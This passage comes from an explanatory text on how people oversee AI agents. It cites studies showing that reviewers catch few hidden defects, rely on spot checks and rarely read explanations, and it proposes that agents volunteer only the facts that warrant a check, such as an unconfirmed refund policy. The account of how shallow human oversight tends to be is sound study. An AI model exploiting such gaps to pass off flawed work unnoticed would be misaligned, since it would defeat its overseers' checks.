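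A reported failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the result needs to be replicated.

People are unlikely to read every explanation carefully. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who described their oversight of agents as spot checks and rules of thumb, not full review. People were no keener to read explanations before language-model agents existed. For *Are Explanations Always Important?*, Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012) had 14 people keep a diary for two weeks about their use of everyday intelligent systems. The participants wanted an explanation in only 7 percent of entries. The researchers also interviewed 21 people separately,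 who tended to feel that viewing an explanation would take more effort than it was worth.

This makes it hard to decide when an agent should explain itself. People will skip most of what it says if it explains everything, but if it waits for a question, it relies on users noticing that something is wrong, and they often don't. A sensible compromise is to give most explanations only when asked, but to volunteer the few facts that should make a person stop and check. Maria's agent could book an ordinary ticket without comment, but before paying for the 9:40 it should tell her that it found no evidence that the ticket was refundable.
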